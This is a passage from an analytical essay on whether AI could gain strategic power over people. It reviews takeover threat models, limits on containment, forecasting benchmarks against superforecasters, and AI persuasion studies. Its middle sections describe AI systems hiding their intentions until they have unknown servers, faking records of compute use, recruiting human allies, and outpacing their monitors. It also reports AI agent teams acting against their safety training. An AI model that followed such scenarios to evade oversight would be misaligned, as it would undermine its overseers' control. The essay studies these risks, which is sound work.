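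According to oliviahelens, both predictions are already failing, because language models forecast better than the median member of the public and GPT-4 out-argued people in most one-on-one debates when it had personal details about them. But neither result meets the terms of the predictions, because the forecasting comparison wasn't with a trained team and people in the debates gave up nothing by changing their minds.

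Even if both predictions came true, they would limit strategic capability only in foresight and one kind of influence. They don't address planning, gaining resources or execution. A strategist also doesn't always need people to act against their interests. The company that wants the electricity grid can offer to build a factory in a legislator's district, and the legislator may benefit from the deal.

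### Thinking and experiments

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, independently argued against the power of pure intelligence in 2008. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he uses the title word for the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them smartly enough. He quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI solves protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly himself expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears.

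His reason is that experiments take time. Cells metabolize at their own speed, so a study of aging can last years however fast the researcher thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but someone still has to test the simulation against real cells. Kelly grants that superhuman AI would speed science up, perhaps significantly. In a shorter restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he writes that solving problems requires intelligence but also data, experience and perseverance. Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions that he says lack evidence, including the belief that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

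Protein folding proved far more solvable by computation than Kelly's argument would suggest, although AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. His argument is stronger in fields without such data. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to society. They argue that an AI would probably have to experiment on people or organizations to improve economic policy beyond what people already know, and that societies are unlikely to allow this quickly or on a large scale. The AI Futures Project suggests that an AI might not need such permission. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a sufficiently efficient learner might extract a good deal of social science from them.

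Both sides are talking about discovery, but much strategy doesn't require discovering anything. Bribery, lobbying, blackmail and patient coalition building are old methods, and their results are well documented. An AI that used them better than its rivals would still have to wait for votes and court rulings, but its rivals would face the same delays.

### Blocking the step from capability to power

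Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as a chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give the system harmless aims before it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead accept unlimited capability and try to stop it from turning into power.

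People who hold this view would limit an AI's power mostly through ordinary engineering. The computer security rule of "least privilege" gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Auditors examine a system before and during its use, and monitors watch for unexpected behavior. Circuit breakers halt activity when it crosses a set threshold, as stock exchanges now halt trading, partly in response to the "Flash Crash" of 2010. Designers can also make actions reversible. An AI system that helps run the electricity grid might read every sensor and recommend repairs but have no authority to sign contracts or move money. Such a system could be excellent at strategy and still have very little situated capability.

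Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to give AI more access only after it has proved reliable. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with a factory. This screening should work well against blundering systems but much less well against one that hides its intentions, as Bostrom's does in the covert phase. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and note that defenders can inspect a system's internals and use AI of their own to detect the deception.

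The AI Futures Project thinks controls of this kind can gain time while AI is near human level, but not much beyond that. Alexander compares them to precautions against email fraud, which are of little use against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much more capable the monitored system is than its monitors, and the two sides disagree about that.

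A human may also want to give an AI power. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can bypass the slow process of organizational adoption. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their economic argument but not their views on safety. Their defense against attackers is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer this to restricting model releases, which they expect would gain a few months at most.

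By their own account, governments have done little to build resilience, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. This weakens the comparison between AI and people using AI. If institutions take decades to absorb new tools, many people facing a hostile system will not yet be using AI well, while the attacker will.

### How carefully institutions adopt AI

Making AI earn its access requires careful institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of algorithms that predict individuals' behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Caution matters because a tool can do well in its developer's tests and then fail in use, as when the health software company Epic's sepsis detection tool missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In self-driving cars,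 Cruise moved aggressively, lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones determine the pace of adoption. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, the chatbot built into X, and it began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI briefly took it down, but millions of people kept asking it factual questions once it was back. Alexander cites one survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The US tariffs of April 2025 resembled the formula that four popular AI models suggested when asked for one, though the government denies using AI to set them.

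Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures show how many people use AI but not what they use it for. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before, and a doctor who does that still makes the decision.

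Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the average user, whose habits determine how fast AI changes the economy, but users who aren't average matter more for strategic power. To influence trade policy, an AI system would need the trust of only a few hurried advisers in the right office, not every civil servant, and it could shape their recommendations without any formal authority. The tariff episode would be an example if the suspicion is correct. The AI Futures Project also expects the decisive early users to be AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow a hospital, and Narayanan and Kapoor left out military use.

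### Self-improving AI and the argument in 2026

The two camps agree on some points. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* group said it expects progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would change as much as the other side thinks. They argue in their newsletter that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

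Narayanan's 2026 keynote makes that condition more prominent. He told the conference that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes future impacts look very different from past ones. Even then, he expects outside bottlenecks to remain, such as clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. He also reported measurements of AI agents over roughly two years in which accuracy rose sharply but reliability, which includes consistency and recognizing one's own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An unreliable agent is poorly suited to carrying out a conspiracy with many steps, at least until its reliability catches up. *At a glance*, the pair's list of their main essays, includes an August 2026 report on two early case studies in which agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

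The keynote also describes a race between people equipped with AI and AI systems acting alone. Narayanan thinks people can ensure they win if they refuse to let AI own and run companies or hire and fire staff, though he expects this to take hard political work. The 2026 version of the argument therefore depends more on people's willingness to withhold authority from AI, even when granting it would be profitable, than on a natural limit on what AI can do.

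## The view that numbers, speed and delegated authority are enough

Some writers believe AI could come to dominate without making any plan that a human could not have made. AI systems no cleverer than a capable person might prevail because there were hundreds of millions of them, because they worked much faster than people, or because people had put them in charge. This view doesn't depend on who is right in the dispute between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect a machine to win by thinking of things people can't, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that there are many such things to find.

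### Karnofsky's arithmetic

The argument from numbers comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AI systems are working together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they could succeed.

Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a developer builds the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, and the developer can then use the same computing power to run copies. He assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. The amount of computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run some 300 million copies for a year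 each.

That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

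People could switch off the servers they know about, so Karnofsky expects the systems to behave well until they have others that nobody knows to switch off. The systems could win over human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and those allies could rent the servers in their own names. The systems might also fake the records of what a company's own computers were doing. Criminal organizations already use front companies and false accounts, so this part of the scenario requires competence more than exceptional intelligence.

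### How many copies could run in 2026

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The figure covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many human workers GPT-5 was equal to. Both start from the 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that GPT-5 probably produced each day. The first method takes a person thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. The second uses a set of software tasks on which GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a person's working day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

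Karnofsky's own figure for the computing needed to run one copy, 10¹⁴ operations a second, gives a lower number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10²⁵ operations a day to run its models, enough for a little over a million copies. So in late 2025 OpenAI fell short of 300 million copies by a factor of between 40 and 260.

That gap could close quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year. If OpenAI kept pace, its 7 million workers would become 300 million in about three years, well before 2036. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series shows capacity for running AI agents growing even faster, by 4.6 times in a year. But according to Epoch AI, growth in the amount of new computing power sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold now. Larger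 models would also use up some of the gain.

The chips are also needed for other work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users, who number around a billion. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, faster than supply. A large number of AI copies working on their own project would therefore take computing power from paying customers or the company's experiments, and someone would probably question it.

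A company could also run fewer copies of an AI, each at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. That forecast concerns superintelligent systems, but speed would help ordinary ones too. If a government called emergency talks about its electricity grid on a Friday evening, each copy would have about a hundred days of thinking time before Sunday evening. A good human team could produce the same negotiating plan, but it would need longer than the weekend.

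### Power that people hand over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might give away the control that Karnofsky's systems have to fight for. It argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without that need. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content, and soldiers and clerks can refuse orders. Oil states that rely on exports more than on taxes have less reason to listen to their citizens, and the paper treats them as a partial precedent.

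AI could make people's work unnecessary, and competition would push institutions to hand that work over. A firm whose AI chooses investments and suppliers well will beat a firm that waits for a manager to approve each choice. States face similar pressure from rival states in defense and economic planning. As fewer people learn skills they expect machines to take over, it becomes harder for people to take the work back.

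Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could rescue another. If AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI profits to support everyone who used to work, citizens will depend on the state for their income, but it will no longer need revenue from them. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers can also spend some of their profits lobbying against rules that would slow them down.

In the grid example, ministry officials might first let an AI system forecast demand, then let it draft the tariffs. Later they might let it negotiate with suppliers, because the suppliers' own AI systems answer in seconds. The minister would still sign everything. After ten years, nobody at the ministry could tell whether a tariff was sensible, and switching the system off would risk blackouts.

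The planner in Bostrom's takeover hides its goal, so a monitor that reads its memory might catch it. The ministry's AI systems may have no hidden goal to find, and each may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough. They propose tracking, for example, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised.

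It is also doubtful that any AI in this story has superhuman strategic capability. None has out-planned the government, because none pursued an outcome the government was trying to prevent. The ministry has still lost control, so no test of strategic skill would detect this danger.

The argument depends on AI becoming so good that human oversight costs more than it saves. While agents remain unreliable, a firm that checks their work may well beat one that doesn't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Holding back is also a competitive disadvantage only when rivals don't do the same. If the law required every bank to have a person approve large loans, no domestic rival could gain by skipping the step. No such law binds rival states, so the pressure to delegate is harder to resist in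 military planning than in banking. Shareholders who let an AI run their firm still own it, though ownership helps them less if they can't follow what the firm is doing.

### Whether numbers add up

The most impressive case for using many agents comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

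It is uncertain how much the number of agents contributed to the result. OpenAI used an internal model, and that model's skill may have mattered more. Separating the two effects would require a run with far fewer copies of the same model.

Mathematics suits large teams of agents because a computer can check the answer. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. With such a checker, 9,999 agents can fail as long as one succeeds, and the failures use up only computing time. A political strategist has to choose one plan from thousands before knowing which will work, and a failed attempt warns the other side.

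Without a checker, the agents have to rely on their combined judgment, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of N copies estimates the chance that a coalition will fall. If their errors have the same variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the copies' errors are independent, the variance of their average estimate shrinks toward zero as copies are added. But if the correlation between errors is 0.5, the variance never falls below half that of a single copy, so ten thousand copies do no better than two independent advisers. The true correlation for political judgments is unknown, but very large teams of bots have done poorly at forecasting. Giving copies different information or instructions would help, though they would still share any errors that came from their training.

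Having more copies also makes a conspiracy harder to hide. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance per year of exposing it, 300 million copies would expose it about 300 times a year. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents like this but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. He compares the AIs to people in a revolution, most of whom avoid doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together. It is plausible that the world would keep using AI if each incident looked like an isolated malfunction, but much less so if investigators found the same plan in several copies.

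In experiments with teams of AI agents, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that teams can get more done than single agents but may also act in ways that conflict with their safety training (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent checks less because it expects the others to check.

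The teams were often more effective, but these results suggest that a group can misbehave even when developers have trained each agent in it to behave safely. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' account better than Karnofsky's. If diffusion of responsibility is part of the cause, teams of AI monitors may have the same weakness.

### When people have AI too

The main objection to the argument from numbers is that people will have AI helpers of their own. If a hostile system can run a million copies of itself, the governments and companies opposing it can run millions of AI systems too, and each improvement in AI will make them harder to out-plan. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives the objection some support. Much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading labs, so copies confined to one lab's machines would face far more computing power elsewhere. But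 OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the rest of the industry in 2025, so their share may grow.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among the owners of AI does not help if the AI systems side with one another. The outcome then depends on how the number and resources of all AI systems compare with those of people. His reply is right if the systems are disloyal to their owners, but he assumes that they are.

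The AI researcher Paul Christiano has examined what would follow if people did have loyal helpers. His "strategy-stealing assumption" is that whatever strategy a hostile AI uses to gain influence, people with similar resources can use a matching one to gain about as much. The name comes from a proof about board games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. If a hostile AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, which therefore stays near 1 percent.

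Christiano offered this as an assumption to examine, and it can fail in several ways. It requires helpers that are both loyal and as capable as the hostile system. Developers might learn to build AI that excels at making money, where results are easy to measure, long before they can build AI that reliably protects what its owners care about. A hostile system could then have a strategy that no loyal system could copy.

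People also have to let their helpers act. Some good strategies may be too complicated for an owner to understand, and a helper that waits for approval will lose time to a rival that doesn't. The helper can keep up if the owner stops asking for explanations, but that is the kind of delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A government could reduce the delay by approving responses in advance, as companies do for theft, but only for threats it had foreseen.

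People and AIs also have different weaknesses. An AI doesn't need food or clean air, and a pandemic that killed most people would not infect it. A hostile AI could therefore make threats that people could not match, although it would still need people for a while to keep its power stations running.

Finally, people may not try to keep their share. Many care more about the next few years than about who holds influence in a century, and some might give money or authority to an AI they trusted. The hostile AI's 1 percent could then grow even if its strategy were no better than anyone else's.

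## Can AI forecast events better than the best people?

Every plan depends on forecasts because, as de Neufville observes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen. The company that wants the electricity grid has to decide whether to make its offer before or after the election, and the better date depends on who will win and what the winner will do. A planner that forecasts badly may spend months winning over a minister who is about to resign.

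Forecasting is also the easiest part of strategic capability to measure, because the answers eventually become known. This makes it a good way to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people.

### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is almost impossible to grade. A 70 percent chance that a coalition survives the winter may have been a sensible forecast even if the coalition falls. Forecasting contests therefore average scores over many questions, usually using the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

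Suppose the event's true probability is q. With probability q it happens and the forecaster scores (1 − p)². Otherwise the forecaster scores p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, because it depends only on the event. The forecaster's own error, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

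If q is 0.8, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a forecaster who says 0.7 expects 0.17. A ten-point error could ruin a plan, yet it adds only 0.01 to the score, a difference luck can easily hide. When the event doesn't happen, which is one time in five, the worse forecaster scores better. The gap between the two would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 250 independent questions of this kind.

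In real life nobody knows q, so a score can't show how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable. Researchers can still look for patterns across many forecasts. *Weighted Brier Score Decompositions for Topically Heterogenous Forecasting Tournaments* describes both calibration and discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who gives every election candidate the historical average chance of winning may be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which candidates to court.

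*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes a Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier), because the Brier score is in squared units. Always answering 50 percent gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The two forecasters in the example would get 60 and about 58.8. The index differs from the percentage of questions answered correctly. A forecaster who says 51 percent for everything that happens and 49 percent for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but gets an index of 51.

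### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Software generates "dataset questions" from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. For example, one question might be whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. "Market questions" come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. These questions more often concern one-off events that call for judgment.

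The superforecasters were clearly ahead of the best AI systems of late 2025. Kučinskas and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.103 for the two leading AI systems, or 70.6 against 67.9 on the index. At the previous rate of progress, AI systems would take a little more than a year to close that gap. A straight line through the earlier results had them matching the superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

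AI reached parity early in that interval. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. The figure was around 15 percent for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

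The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, though failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and planned a new round for the fall of 2026. No results from that round had appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed the announcement within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts they are compared with date from July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. The AI systems have also answered different questions from the people, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.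 Developers also enter many systems, and one superforecaster remarks in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with enough attempts, some AI will eventually pass the human score by chance.

Another complaint is that many of the questions reward looking things up quickly, as do some of the market questions. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Government and corporate clients tend to ask about unfamiliar risks, for which there is much less data.

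The third objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price on market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before rates were cut in September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI was below 90 for a time.

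The copying objection is the easiest to check, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested it on 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, so they would have improved by copying it exactly. An entrant that only copied the price would get a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters got 75.6 and Cassi's system got 76.6, so copying can't account for either result. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that the market's 36 percent looked about right.

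Even these two leads over the market are a little uncertain. Among 527 entries, a few will look good by luck, and once Dominus allows for that, no entry demonstrably beats the market price. But other people had singled out Cassi's system and the superforecasters before the analysis, so it is fair to test them separately, and both beat the market price on that test.

A system by the computer scientist Kevin Murphy is better evidence that AI can improve on a market price. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. It makes five independent attempts at every question and combines them. On past ForecastBench market questions, the market price alone had an index of 81.5. The program did worse than the market without seeing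 the price, scoring 77.1. Its full version, which saw the price and adjusted its own answers for calibration, did better than the market, scoring 85.2. Murphy tried to block the program from reading later news, but an audit found that about 1.5 percent of the material leaked.

The copying objection therefore holds for most systems but not for the best ones. The complaint about the 2024 snapshot is harder to answer with ForecastBench data, because that would take a new set of human forecasts. Good Judgment did publish new forecasts for the US midterms. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average Brier score for 16 races was 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. One race was still undecided, but its result would not have changed the order. This suggests that people can forecast more accurately than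 market prices do. But the sample is small, all 16 races took place on one night under the same national mood, and the comparison included no AI.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus has run a fairer contest since 2024. In its FutureEval series, professional forecasters with strong records answer new questions at the same time as AI programs, or bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals had three days for each question in spring 2026 and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots, which answered in the last hour and a half. It picked the ten bots on the opposing team by their results on other questions, so that no bot could qualify through luck on the scored questions. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, or an average when the answer was a number.

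The score for a question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and h is the probability the human team gave to it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
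| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about a quarter of one percent less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93 percent of the time.

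These results answer much of Good Judgment's criticism. The human forecasts are new, the people can confer, and the bots can't see what they say. In July Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the professionals had won by a large margin, which was true in 2024 and 2025 but no longer is. The questions are still short-term, though, and they range from Tesla deliveries to global temperatures, so the average could hide a weakness in geopolitics.

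Individual professionals still look slightly stronger than individual bots. In Wilson's rankings, people took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, and nine of the top ten in the spring. The best bots gain more from being combined, but only up to a point. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. The extra bots were mostly weaker forecasters, and taking the median doesn't help much when most of the forecasts come from them. An AI strategist with many advisers would still have to work out which ones to listen to.

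### The Metaculus Cup

AI has also begun to win in open competition. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament of about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, two people finished ahead of Preseen's bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recounts that in July, Metaculus users put the chance of any bot winning the summer Cup at only 15 percent. By August 20, a bot called laertes was leading, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first Cup win by an AI.

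The win is a milestone, but it is weaker evidence than FutureEval. With fifty questions and a large field, the winner needs luck as well as skill. The rankings also depend considerably on how many questions each entrant answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives the example of one of Metaculus's own simple bots, which came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has some interest in the result, compares the Cups to exhibition matches. The next Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

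### What parity does to the prediction

The best AI systems now match the best human forecasters. Two separate tests support this, including a Metaculus test that uses a live human team. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" the top humans, but nobody has shown a clear AI lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but it is much less safe than it was in mid-2025, when the bots were losing badly. It will keep holding only if the bots stop improving, or nearly stop, at about the level of a good human team. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer is too small to show whether they have. With about a hundred questions per season, a modest AI lead could also go undetected. The 95 percent interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots might already have been a couple of points better.

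The professionals' 11-point lead in the summer of 2024 would surely count as meaningful, but a lead of one or two points might not. Human forecasters also use AI for research, so if better models help both teams equally, the gap could stay near zero while both become much more accurate.

Astral Codex Ten, usually a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, has found this prediction the hardest of theirs to refute. It expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. If bots level off near the accuracy of the best people while their underlying models keep improving at other things, the natural explanation will be that the remaining error is irreducible. If bots become much more accurate than the best people, then human accuracy was not the limit, and the same argument about persuasion will also look weaker.

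Some of the remaining error is clearly reducible. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. A single miss is weak evidence, since 5 percent events do happen, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They usually rely on how often similar things have happened before, which works worst in very new situations, as a contest for power involving a superhuman machine would be.

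An AI that only matched the best human forecasters would still let a planner ask many more questions, because each forecast would be faster and cheaper. Astral Codex Ten asked one AI forecaster whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a 7 percent chance. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Hiring a human team for such a question can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. An AI working for the grid company could ask about every legislator every morning. If the ministry did the same, the advantage would go to whichever side asked better questions.

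### Foreseeing the effects of one's own moves

Tournament questions are about events that the forecast won't affect. A strategist mostly needs to predict how their own actions would change what happens. A grid company, for example, wants to know how the regulator will rule with and without lobbying, and whether the difference is worth the money.

Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, are the first step beyond ordinary forecasting. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year ago, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the top superforecasters. A new benchmark should give a better measure in a few months.

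A good conditional forecast can still mislead a planner. Suppose public opinion is hostile to a company in half of cases and friendly in the rest, and companies lobby in 80 percent of the hostile cases but only 20 percent of the friendly ones. Suppose also that lobbying raises a company's chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent when opinion is hostile, and from 70 to 80 percent when it is friendly. Overall, companies that lobby win 40 percent of the time, and those that don't win 60 percent. A forecaster who knows only that a company is lobbying should therefore lower their estimate of its chances. But a company that took this forecast as advice and stopped lobbying would lower its own chances by ten points.

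The planner needs to know what the company's lobbying would cause if everything else stayed the same. One approach is to make a conditional forecast for every combination of the other factors that matter, such as public opinion and the state of the economy. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but an AI could forecast them all with some extra computing. Alexander writes that at least one company tries something like this. No study shows how well the approach works, and it fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

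Scoring such forecasts is harder than making them, because once the company has lobbied, nobody can observe what the regulator would have done otherwise, so there is no outcome to put into the Brier score. The institute's researchers are avoiding this problem by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the effect of the change. That should show whether AI systems that forecast well also understand what their own moves would do.

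Even a good causal estimate may miss how opponents will respond. The lobbying figures come from cases in which regulators behaved as usual. If the ministry realizes that an AI is choosing the company's moves, it may refuse meetings, demand that every contact be public or change the law on who can own a grid. A Freeciv player can also respond to a clever move, but only within the rules of the game.

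## Can AI persuade better than the best people?

A strategist who foresees an unfavorable ruling still has to change the regulator's mind. In short text conversations, AI systems are now more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. But nearly all of the evidence comes from paid volunteers with little at stake, and the campaigns that tried AI persuasion on ordinary voters in 2026 have shown little effect.

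### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding contest so far between AI and human persuaders. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments in which persuaders tried to sway 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. They registered each design in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterward.

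In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and gave a new rating. Software assigned them at random to a person or an AI model without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in final ratings between the people they talked to and the control group, adjusted for first ratings.

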